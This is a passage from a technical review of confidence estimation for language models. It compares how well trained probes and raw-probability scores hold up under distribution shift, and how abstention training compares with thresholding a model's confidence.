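Training on GPT-5's ratings raised five of the six scores, and the PubmedQA probe trained on summaries still scored 0.46, well above chance. Part of this gain may come from the probes learning patterns specific to GPT-5's ratings, since GPT-5 also rated the test answers. When AlignScore rated the short answers instead, training on GPT-5's labels improved the out-of-domain scores by only 0.04 and 0.01. On PubmedQA, the probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored −0.08 in-domain by AlignScore's ratings, so the two sets of ratings differ on which long answers are good. The near-chance results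 on long answers are therefore less certain than the losses on short ones.

### Why the ranking fails

When a probe fails on new data, the evidence suggests that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but in a different form.

Suppose a hidden state consisted of two numbers. A linear probe multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. On trivia questions, right answers have hidden states near (1, 0) and wrong answers near (−1, 0), so the probe learns the weights 1 and 0. On science questions, right answers lie near (−0.2, 1) and wrong ones near (0.2, −1). The trivia probe scores the right answers at about −0.2 and the wrong ones at about 0.2, so it ranks the wrong answers above the right ones. A probe trained on the science questions would learn a large weight for the second number and rank all the right answers higher.

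Stacey and colleagues found signs of this in Llama's real hidden states. They compressed layer 16's activations into two dimensions chosen to predict answer quality. For TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.55 to 0.60 on every training set. On TriviaQA's test questions, it was 0.54 after in-domain training, 0.26 after leave-one-out training and 0.27 after training on summaries. For PubmedQA, the test correlation fell from 0.35 to slightly below zero. Since a linear probe can fit each dataset separately, they conclude that the information is still there but lies along different directions in different datasets.

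*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the angle between two such directions. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, had a below-chance AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers. The same kind of probe reached 0.99 when refitted on HaluEval. The two directions were about 85 degrees apart (absolute cosine 0.08). This pair is an extreme case, and the paper excludes it from its transfer averages.

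If probes transfer poorly because of the direction they learn, training on several datasets at once should help, since the probe must find a direction that works for all of them. *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes jointly on three datasets and tested them on another, and transfer improved on all five instruction-tuned models. For three of those models, AUROC rose by 23 to 42 points on SciQ and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set. Stacey and colleagues also got their best out-of-domain results on short answers from probes trained on nine datasets, although those nine included other question-answering sets.

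Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the directions separating true statements from false ones appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Probe performance also varied with task difficulty. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and how well the probe generalized. A developer who moves a probe to a new product may therefore change the truth direction by rewriting the prompt, even if the questions stay the same.

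### Which activations transfer best

Stacey and colleagues tested probes on different layers of six language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows PRR averaged over the models and over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA.

| Layer that the probe reads | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several sets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
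| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The last layer scores 0.04 below the middle layer in-domain, but 0.15 below it and close to chance when the probe is trained on a different task. A developer who chose the layer using only familiar data would see little reason to avoid the last layer, which many earlier studies used. For Qwen 2.5 3B, however, a layer eight places after the middle one did better, scoring 0.34 in the leave-one-out setting, compared with 0.09 for the middle layer.

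The choice of tokens matters most when a probe is trained on a different task. A probe can read the hidden state of the answer's last token or average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. Across the six models, the last token scored 0.57 in-domain and averaging scored 0.59, and both scored 0.27 in the leave-one-out setting. After training on a different task, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token only 0.08. On Llama, even a randomly chosen answer token transferred better to a different task than the last one, scoring 0.24 against 0.16.

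The design of the probe mattered less than its inputs. A four-layer network, a small transformer and a simple linear probe trained in small steps all scored between 0.24 and 0.29 in the leave-one-out setting when they read the same middle-layer activations. Only linear probes fitted in a single calculation scored lower, between 0.12 and 0.22. Extra data from the same sources did not reliably help. When the Llama probe was trained on a different task from the one it was tested on, four times as many examples raised its score only from 0.30 to 0.32, and twice as many lowered it to 0.17.

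### Falling back on sequence probability

Probes do well near their training data, and sequence probability does well on short answers everywhere, so Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It first measures how unusual a question is by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance of its hidden state from the average training example, scaled by how much the training examples vary in each direction. The method then ranks this distance among those of the training examples and divides the rank by the number of training examples plus one. The result, R, ranges from near 0 for a typical example to near 1 for an unusual one.

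The method converts the sequence probability and the probe score to ranks so that they share a scale, then combines them. The weight on sequence probability is R + 0.5 when R is at most 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the probe gets the remaining weight. When R = 0.2, for example, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3. When R is 0.5 or more, the probe has no effect.

If familiar questions are spread evenly over the values of R, the probe gets zero weight on half of them and an average weight of only 0.125 over all of them. The combination still improves the in-domain ranking, as these short-answer results show.

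| Model | Confidence score | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Three other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama | Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Llama | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma | Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | Middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemma | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

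In the three settings furthest from the training data, Hybrid Back-Off has the same score as sequence probability, because almost every question looks unusual and the method does not use the probe. This avoids the drop in score from relying on a trained probe but does not produce a better signal in a new domain. The only out-of-domain gain is 0.04 for Llama in the leave-one-out setting, where Gemma loses 0.03. Stacey and colleagues had used SciQ to choose between two versions of the weighting, and on TriviaQA and CoQA alone, the Llama gain shrinks to 0.02.

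The older hybrid HUQ-SATMD does the reverse, relying on sequence probability for familiar questions and adding the distance score for unfamiliar ones, on the theory that distance is informative there. The earlier table contradicts this theory, since the hybrid did well in the leave-one-out setting but scored 0.25 or less under larger shifts.

Hybrid Back-Off cannot help on long answers, because the score it falls back on is no better than chance there. It scored 0.20 in-domain with Llama, below the probe's 0.32, and between −0.10 and 0.01 in every out-of-domain setting with either model.

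### Compressed features in a second study

In *From Signals to Transfer* (first posted June 2026), Srey, Wu and colleagues asked which signals a probe should use. They compared 19 features on seven datasets from three tasks: short questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They used five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the answers to about 800 questions from one dataset, then tested it on the rest of that dataset, on other datasets from the same task, and on datasets from the other tasks.

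The table shows AUROC for some of these features. The lookback ratio is the share of each attention head's attention that goes to the prompt instead of the answer written so far. Internal variance compresses the model's state into three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The in-domain column averages five models and the transfer columns appear to cover only Qwen3 8B, so the safest comparisons are within a column.

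| What the probe reads | In-domain | Other dataset, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average top-token probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

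Raw hidden states and attention performed best in-domain. They kept most of their advantage on other datasets from the same task but lost it on different tasks, where internal variance performed clearly better. Srey and colleagues conclude that compressed and structured features are more robust under transfer. Their conclusion fits internal variance better than the group as a whole, because the lookback ratio fell almost to chance on different tasks. When the researchers repeated the transfer test with Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of individual features changed substantially, and no feature dominated.

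Some of the robustness may also be luck. One component of internal variance had an AUROC of 0.53 in-domain and 0.72 on other datasets from the same task, and there is no reason why unfamiliar data should make a feature more informative. A linear probe on a single number can learn only whether a high value is a good or a bad sign, so it ranks questions either by that number or in exactly the reverse order. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test questions in nearly opposite orders. By chance, a probe can learn the wrong sign from in-domain data and the right one from another dataset.

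The two studies seem to disagree about the lookback ratio, which was among the best in-domain features for Srey and colleagues but scored a PRR of only 0.27 for Stacey and colleagues. The difference probably arises because Stacey and colleagues fitted their probe with ordinary linear regression in one calculation, the approach that did worst in their own comparison of designs. Both studies found that larger probes generally did worse than linear ones after a change of dataset, and that in-domain results predicted transfer poorly.

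### Whether the two studies agree about raw probability

The in-domain AUROC of 0.57 in the last table is for a feature that Srey and colleagues call maximum sequence probability, which differs from sequence probability as other studies define it. The feature averages the probability of the most likely token at each step of the answer, then passes the result through a trained probe. The score therefore doesn't establish that raw probability is a weak signal in-domain.

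Averaging over tokens instead of multiplying, and training a probe instead of using a fixed rule, can both hurt performance. Stacey and colleagues tested perplexity, which also averages over tokens. On SciQ, one of the seven datasets, it scored 0.20 with Llama and 0.18 with Gemma, against 0.58 and 0.61 for sequence probability. On CoQA and TriviaQA the two were about equal. The prompts for the yes-or-no and multiple-choice sets add to the problem because they require the model to write "Answer:" before its choice, so averaging gives less weight to the one token that matters. A trained probe can also learn the wrong sign, which can't happen under a fixed rule that higher probability means higher confidence.

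A later experiment by Srey and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it includes probability scores that need no training. Three models wrote short texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. A second model split each text into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each claim was true. Some probes learned from 256 claims in a set of biographies, and others from about 7,000 answers to the seven question sets. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of texts, not including the biographies used for training.

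| Confidence score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average top-token probability, untrained | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of token probabilities, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Last hidden state, trained on question sets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
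| Internal variance, trained on question sets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The hidden-state probes never beat the untrained scores and fall well behind them with Qwen and Llama. On new claims from the biographies they were trained on, the probes had scored 0.78 against entropy's 0.67 with Qwen and 0.74 against 0.69 with Gemma, but only 0.66 against 0.76 with Llama. Much as on short answers, the probes lead in-domain on some models but lose that lead in a new domain.

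Internal variance ties with the untrained scores. One of its three inputs is the entropy of the token probabilities, which did as well without training, so the probe may be relying mostly on raw probability. Once trained, it takes no more compute to run than an untrained score and needs no labels from the new domain, but developers have little reason to prefer it based on these results.

Both studies found that, outside its training domain, a probe on hidden states ranks answers no better than a well-chosen raw probability score, and often worse. They differ on long texts, where sequence probability for a whole answer was at chance but token probabilities for single claims were moderately informative. Vashurin and colleagues had also found that probabilities worked for single claims in biographies, so splitting a long answer into claims may matter more than the choice of score.

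The claim-level figures also have weaknesses. GPT-5.4 mini had reference documents only for the biographies used in training and judged the other claims from its own knowledge. Some domains also had few errors. About 95% of Gemma's 637 claims about books were correct, so the AUROC for books is based on about 29 errors.

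## Cases where a trained signal held up better under shift

In tests by Stacey and colleagues, sequence probability was hard to beat when answers were short. In other tasks, a model's raw probability is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, so it is easier for a trained signal to beat. One hypothesis is that trained signals do better where raw confidence is already weak or where the shift is mild. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 can be used to test this.

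### A probe on the path through the layers

The largest gains over MaxProb come from a study without a change of domain. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) tested nine language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. Its probe only reorders the answers the model already chose.

In each layer of a language model, a component called the MLP adds a vector to the model's internal state, and the running total of these vectors traces a path. The probe describes the path with eleven numbers per layer. One is the straight-line distance from the start to the current point, divided by the length of the path so far. If the first two steps are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the path is 7 units long but ends 5 units from its start, so the ratio is 0.71. A straight path would have a ratio of 1. Other numbers measure unusually large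 steps and sharp turns. A logistic regression combines all these numbers with MaxProb.

| Model | Questions | AURC, MaxProb | AURC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU (exam questions) | 50.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluSum (document summaries) | 42.2 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HaluSum | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag (common sense) | 30.1 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 7.3 | 5.3 |
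| Llama 3.1 8B | CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The probe beat MaxProb on 41 of the 45 pairs of model and dataset. It gained 11.5 to 21.8 points in the five cases where MaxProb's AURC was above 40. But a high AURC can also come from hard questions. MaxProb had an AURC of about 30 in the third and fourth rows of the table, but the probe gained 20.2 points in one and 3.3 in the other.

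The researchers fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset. In preliminary tests that left one dataset out of training, the probe beat MaxProb in only some cases. The warning signs also differed between datasets. For Qwen2.5 14B, they were concentrated in the last quarter of the layers on HaluSum and spread across the layers on CosmosQA. The study is therefore good evidence that a probe can correct a weak MaxProb, but it offers little support for using a probe in a new domain.

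### Judges on unseen benchmarks

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two responses. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. After the judge writes out its reasoning, the probe uses activations from a middle layer at the last token. The training data were 4,000 comparisons, half about human preferences and half about correctness in areas such as mathematics, science and coding.

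They then tested the probes on two unseen benchmarks. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of correct and incorrect responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs and leans towards chat. The shift to JudgeBench is mild, since the task is the same and many subjects overlap with the training data.

The main comparison leaves out raw probability and measures calibration instead of ranking. On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest calibration error by the study's main measure for all six judges. On RewardBench, its error was higher than that of the judge's stated confidence for all six. The judges' average accuracy probably explains much of this difference. It was 67% on JudgeBench and 86% on RewardBench, compared with 58% to 79% on parts of the training data. A probe that has learned to expect about two-thirds of verdicts to be correct will be underconfident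 when almost 90% are.

A separate comparison on JudgeBench measures ranking and includes MaxProb. J1 judges are versions with extra training in judging, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Judge | MaxProb | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |
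| J1 Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |

The probe beat MaxProb for every judge, by 0.04 to 0.20, but MaxProb was close to chance for most of them. One likely reason is that the judge argues for one response before writing its verdict, so the verdict token gets a probability near 1 whether or not the argument is sound.

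The trained probe has a much smaller advantage over stated confidence, which a developer gets by asking the judge for a number. Its AUROC lead was 0.02 or less for five of the seven judges, and it was behind on GPT-OSS. With 620 pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so most of these differences could be noise.

### Predicting how far off a number is

A raw probability is a particularly poor guide when the answer is a quantity. A model that estimates a meal's carbohydrates may split its probability among 41, 42 and 43 grams, all good answers, and so give each one a low probability. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a signal to predict the size of the error.

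They used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains two networks together. The actor writes the answer, and the critic predicts the reward the actor will get. Developers normally discard the critic after training. Dhaliwal and colleagues made the reward depend on the error, so the critic's prediction can serve as confidence. One version of the reward is minus the error. The other is

reward = 8 × exp(−error² / 200)

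An exact answer earns a reward of 8, an error of 7.5 grams earns 6.0, and an error of 30 grams earns 0.09. If the critic predicts these rewards correctly, dividing its prediction by 8 gives a confidence of about 1, 0.75 or 0.01.

The actors and critics were Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Some estimated carbohydrates from English meal descriptions and were also tested on descriptions in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. Others estimated the prices of household appliances and, for the shifted test, electronics.

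The measure is AUSE, the area under the sparsification error. It works like excess AURC but uses the average size of the error instead of the error rate, so lower is better. The table averages over both model sizes and both rewards. Answer probability is the average probability of the tokens in the number.

| Test data | Average error | AUSE, answer probability | AUSE, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals in English | 11.3 g | 5.4 | 2.8 |
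| Meals in five other languages | 23.5 g | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Appliances | $13.3 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| Electronics | $18.1 | 13.5 | 3.8 |

AUSE grows with the size of the errors, so it has to be compared with the average error. The critic's AUSE was about a quarter of the average error on meals and a fifth on prices, and neither fraction changed noticeably under shift. This is the strongest result for a trained signal among these studies.

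Answer probability was a stronger baseline on meals than on prices. If errors followed an exponential distribution, ranking answers at random would give an AUSE of about 64% of the average error. Answer probability scored 42% to 48% on meals, which is moderately useful, and about 75% on prices, which is probably no better than chance. The critic's lead was largest on prices, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also beat answer probability on meals in other languages, where answer probability was informative and the average error had doubled.

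Some of the critic's success may come from detecting large quantities. A model that is off by 20% makes an error of $2 on a $10 part and $12 on a $60 one. A critic can therefore rank errors fairly well by predicting larger errors for expensive products, without assessing how reliable each estimate is. The study doesn't compare the critic with a score based only on the predicted price or weight, which would take almost no extra computation.

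### Code in another language or from another benchmark

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, varied both the strength of the baseline and the size of the shift. Two models, Qwen3-Coder 30B and gpt-oss 20B, each wrote up to ten programs per problem, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. The true labels came from running the programs on tests.

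The scores had to predict either program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, which is whether the model's "Yes" or "No" is right. The raw score is the probability of "Yes" for program correctness and the probability of the answer the model gave for verdict correctness.

Campos and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe with two methods that first look for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find it, they take two programs that the model judged correctly, copy part of the hidden state from one judgment into the other, and check whether the second judgment switches to the first one's verdict. Training finds six directions in the hidden state along which this copying works. The first method, a value probe, reads the hidden state only along these directions. The second, counterfactual simulation, copies a program's state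 into 16 other judgments and measures how consistently they adopt its verdict.

In the language shift, they trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, using different problems from the same collection. In the benchmark shift, the language stayed Python but the tasks changed between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that call software libraries). The figures are AUROCs on the shifted data.

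| Predicting | Model | Shift | Raw probability | Linear probe | Value probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | Language | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Verdict | Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Verdict | gpt-oss | Language | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Verdict | gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
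| Verdict | gpt-oss | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Language | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Program | Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Program | gpt-oss | Language | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Program | gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
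| Program | gpt-oss | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The best-known result, in the first row, comes from a change of programming language. On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.73 in the new language, compared with 0.67 for the linear probe and 0.64 for raw probability. All three trained methods had scored 0.76 in the training language. The value probe beat the best method without the copying step by 0.042 on average, with a 95% margin of 0.021. On gpt-oss, neither copying-based method was significantly ahead of the linear probe.

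The choice of the six directions matters as well as their small number. Campos and colleagues' value probe scored 0.70 to 0.75 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts under language shift when fitted on the learned directions, but 0.48 to 0.61 when fitted on random sets of six. On gpt-oss, however, value probes from the layers where copying switched the verdict most reliably did no better than probes on random directions, so a direction can control what the model answers without carrying information about whether the answer is right.

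Most of the trained methods' advantage comes from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues computed AUROC only over pairs of programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods fell to about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts under language shift. For program correctness, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's state before it had written any code scored 0.89 in the training language, the same as a probe that read the finished program. A score that mostly reflects problem difficulty helps a developer decide which problems need testing, but helps little in choosing among several programs for one problem.

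### Confidence before the answer

A score that depends mostly on the question can be computed before the model answers, so the system can abstain without generating an answer. Raw answer probability isn't available that early, so studies of these scores compare trained signals with other baselines.

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and then answer. Their method, CoCA, samples several responses to each question and uses the share that are right as the target confidence. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.75, and a stated confidence of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.04, the square of the gap. This penalty applies to the confidence tokens, while the answer tokens get a separate reward for being right. When Li and colleagues trained for accuracy first and then only for confidence, the model learned to state a confidence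 near zero and refuse to answer, which made its confidence accurate.

The training data was mathematics and the test data was code and factual questions, a much larger shift than a new programming language. The baselines included a probe on the model's hidden states and an assessor, a separate small language model that reads the question and predicts whether the main model will answer correctly. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 models.

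| Confidence signal | Model size | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Assessor | 3B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CoCA | 3B | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe | 7B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Assessor | 7B | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CoCA | 7B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The probe and the assessor lost about 0.2 or more outside mathematics. CoCA did better than both on code and factual questions, although its 7B version was the weakest of the three on mathematics. Some of the mathematics sets are small, so those averages are noisy.

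The only probability baseline, the average probability of the words in the question, is weak, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.55. Majority voting is a stronger untrained baseline that samples many answers and uses the share that agree as confidence. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, it scored 0.75 on factual questions and 0.69 on code, while a CoCA model with a shorter training run scored 0.70 and 0.74. The two perform about equally well outside mathematics, but CoCA's confidence takes about 10 tokens, while majority voting used about 1,700 to 2,000 on these questions.

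Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, also score confidence against the share of a model's answers that are right, estimated from 100 samples per question. They use the Brier score to compare probes with two scores that the model gives before answering: its stated confidence, and the probability of "Yes" when it is asked whether it can answer correctly.

Which signal did better depended on the model. For Olmo 3 7B, the probe had the lowest error on all seven datasets. For gpt-oss 20B, stated confidence matched or beat the probe on all seven after isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to convert each score to a typical accuracy without reversing the order of any two scores. The main results don't separate familiar from unfamiliar questions, so they cannot show which signal holds up better under shift. They do suggest that the quality of an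 untrained score varies enough between models to change whether a trained signal does better.

### Weak baselines and mild shifts

The table compares the size of the shift with the strength of raw probability in each study. The hypothesis can be tested on the studies that have both values.

| Study | Shift | Raw probability on the test data | Trained signal against raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
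| *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* | None | Weak to strong | Better on 41 of 45 pairs |
| Radharapu and colleagues | Mild: same task, new benchmark | Near chance for most judges | AUROC higher by 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues, prices | Moderate: new product category | Probably no better than chance | Much better |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues, meals | Large: new languages, error doubles | Moderate | Better |
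| Campos and colleagues, language | Mild: same kind of problem | AUROC 0.54 to 0.76 | Linear probe: level to 0.13 higher |
| Campos and colleagues, benchmark | Large: different kind of task | AUROC 0.54 to 0.82 | Linear probe: 0.15 lower to 0.01 higher |
| Li and colleagues | Large: mathematics to code and facts | Not tested | Unknown |
| Yang and colleagues | Not separated | Not tested | Unknown |

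The code study gives the cleanest test because it keeps the models, labels and methods the same. Under the mild shift, the linear probe never fell behind raw probability, and it gained most (0.13) where raw probability was weakest. Under the large shift, it lost in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. Three of those losses, of 0.07 to 0.12, came where raw probability had an AUROC of 0.60 or less, so a weak baseline was not enough for the probe to win. The results fit the hypothesis better if it requires both weak raw confidence and a mild shift, rather than either one, because the large gains came where both conditions held.

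The value probe is less sensitive to the size of the shift. Over the eight benchmark-shift cases, its average difference from raw probability was almost exactly zero. It did clearly worse in one case and clearly better in another. A developer who used it would have gained nothing on average but would usually have avoided the linear probe's losses.

The critic doesn't fit either version of the rule, since it beat raw probability on meals in other languages despite a large shift and a moderate baseline. Unlike the other signals, it predicts how far off the model's number is likely to be, which is what an operator wants to know. Raw probability measures how sure the model is of that particular number. A trained signal may keep its lead under shift when the raw score measures the wrong quantity.

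When MaxProb is weak, it also makes sense to try other untrained scores before training one. For the judges, one such score, stated confidence, closed most of the gap. Where no untrained score works, a trained one may still be too poor to use, as Stacey and colleagues found on long answers.

None of these studies applied one threshold to a mix of familiar and unfamiliar data, the setting in which Kamath and colleagues' calibrator gained most. A trained signal that only matches raw probability on shifted data alone could still be useful in a product that receives both kinds of question, if it detects the unfamiliar ones.

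## Training a model to abstain compared with thresholding its confidence

In the methods described so far, the model answers every question and a separate rule determines which answers to show. Abstention training instead trains the model to withhold answers itself. Models trained this way often make far fewer errors, but only part of that reduction comes from better answers, and the rest comes from answering fewer questions.

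### Three ways to teach a model to abstain

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples. They ran the model once on every training question and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the questions and correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the correct answers to the questions it had missed with phrases such as "It is not known", so that it learned to refuse outright.

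*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer gets a reward of +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a chance p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same −1 as errors, guessing never scored worse than abstaining, and the model almost stopped abstaining.

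TruthRL samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four responses is correct, two are wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstention does better than average and becomes more likely. If the other three are all correct, the average is 0.75 and the abstention becomes less likely.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining works badly when questions are very hard or very easy for the model. They gave 0 for an error, 1 for a correct answer and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. Llama 3.1 8B, which is weak at mathematics, drifted towards abstaining on every mathematics problem when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more. Qwen3 8B, which solves most of the problems, hardly ever abstained.

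UCPO adjusts the credit for abstaining to the model's current results. If R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses in a group, an abstention gets this fraction of the credit for a right answer:

fraction = W / (U + W) × (1 − U) − R / (R + W) × U

The fraction is 0.42 with two right answers and four wrong ones, and drops to 0.04 with five right and one wrong, with two abstentions in each case.

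### One trained model gives one point

A model trained to abstain has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point on the risk-coverage plane instead of a curve. The "I am sure" version of R-Tuning is a partial exception, because the probability of "sure" can be used as a confidence score.

Papers on abstention training often report the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Withholding answers at random also lowers this rate. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. R-Tuning had the lowest hallucination rate of five methods, but only because it abstained on 91% of the problems. Coverage and risk in the table are calculated from the other three columns.

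| Method | Right | Wrong (hallucination rate) | Abstained | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | 8.8% | 72.7% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 97.3% | 13.1% |

In a 2026 paper that separates answering from abstaining, Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that risk alone can also mislead. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy has a lower risk than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. They therefore set the threshold on an ordinary model so that it answers as many questions as the abstention-trained one, and compare error rates at that matched coverage.

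### Splitting risk into two abilities

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. The system withholds 50 of the answers, of which 30 are wrong. Ten of the 50 remaining answers are wrong, so the risk is 20%. Withholding 50 at random would remove about 20 wrong answers and leave the risk at about 40%.

Training can also lower risk by changing the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count the errors that remain:

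errors left = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk at coverage c:

risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. Answering ability, G_ans, is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. In the example, c is 0.5, r₀ is 0.4, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 30/50 = 0.6, so the risk is 0.8 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.2. If training also corrected five more answers than it made wrong, G_ans would be 5/50 = 0.1 and the risk would fall to 10%, although the system would be no better at choosing which questions to withhold. A threshold never changes an answer, so its G_ans is always zero.

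An abstention-trained model gives no answer to the questions it declines, so G_dis is based on the starting model's answers. The split therefore counts an abstention as good even if the model learned to answer the question during training.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, without access to documents, on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared TruthRL with three scores that need no training, each applied to the starting model at the same coverage as TruthRL. The table shows averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

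| Method | Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Net gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 59.5% | about 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | about 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

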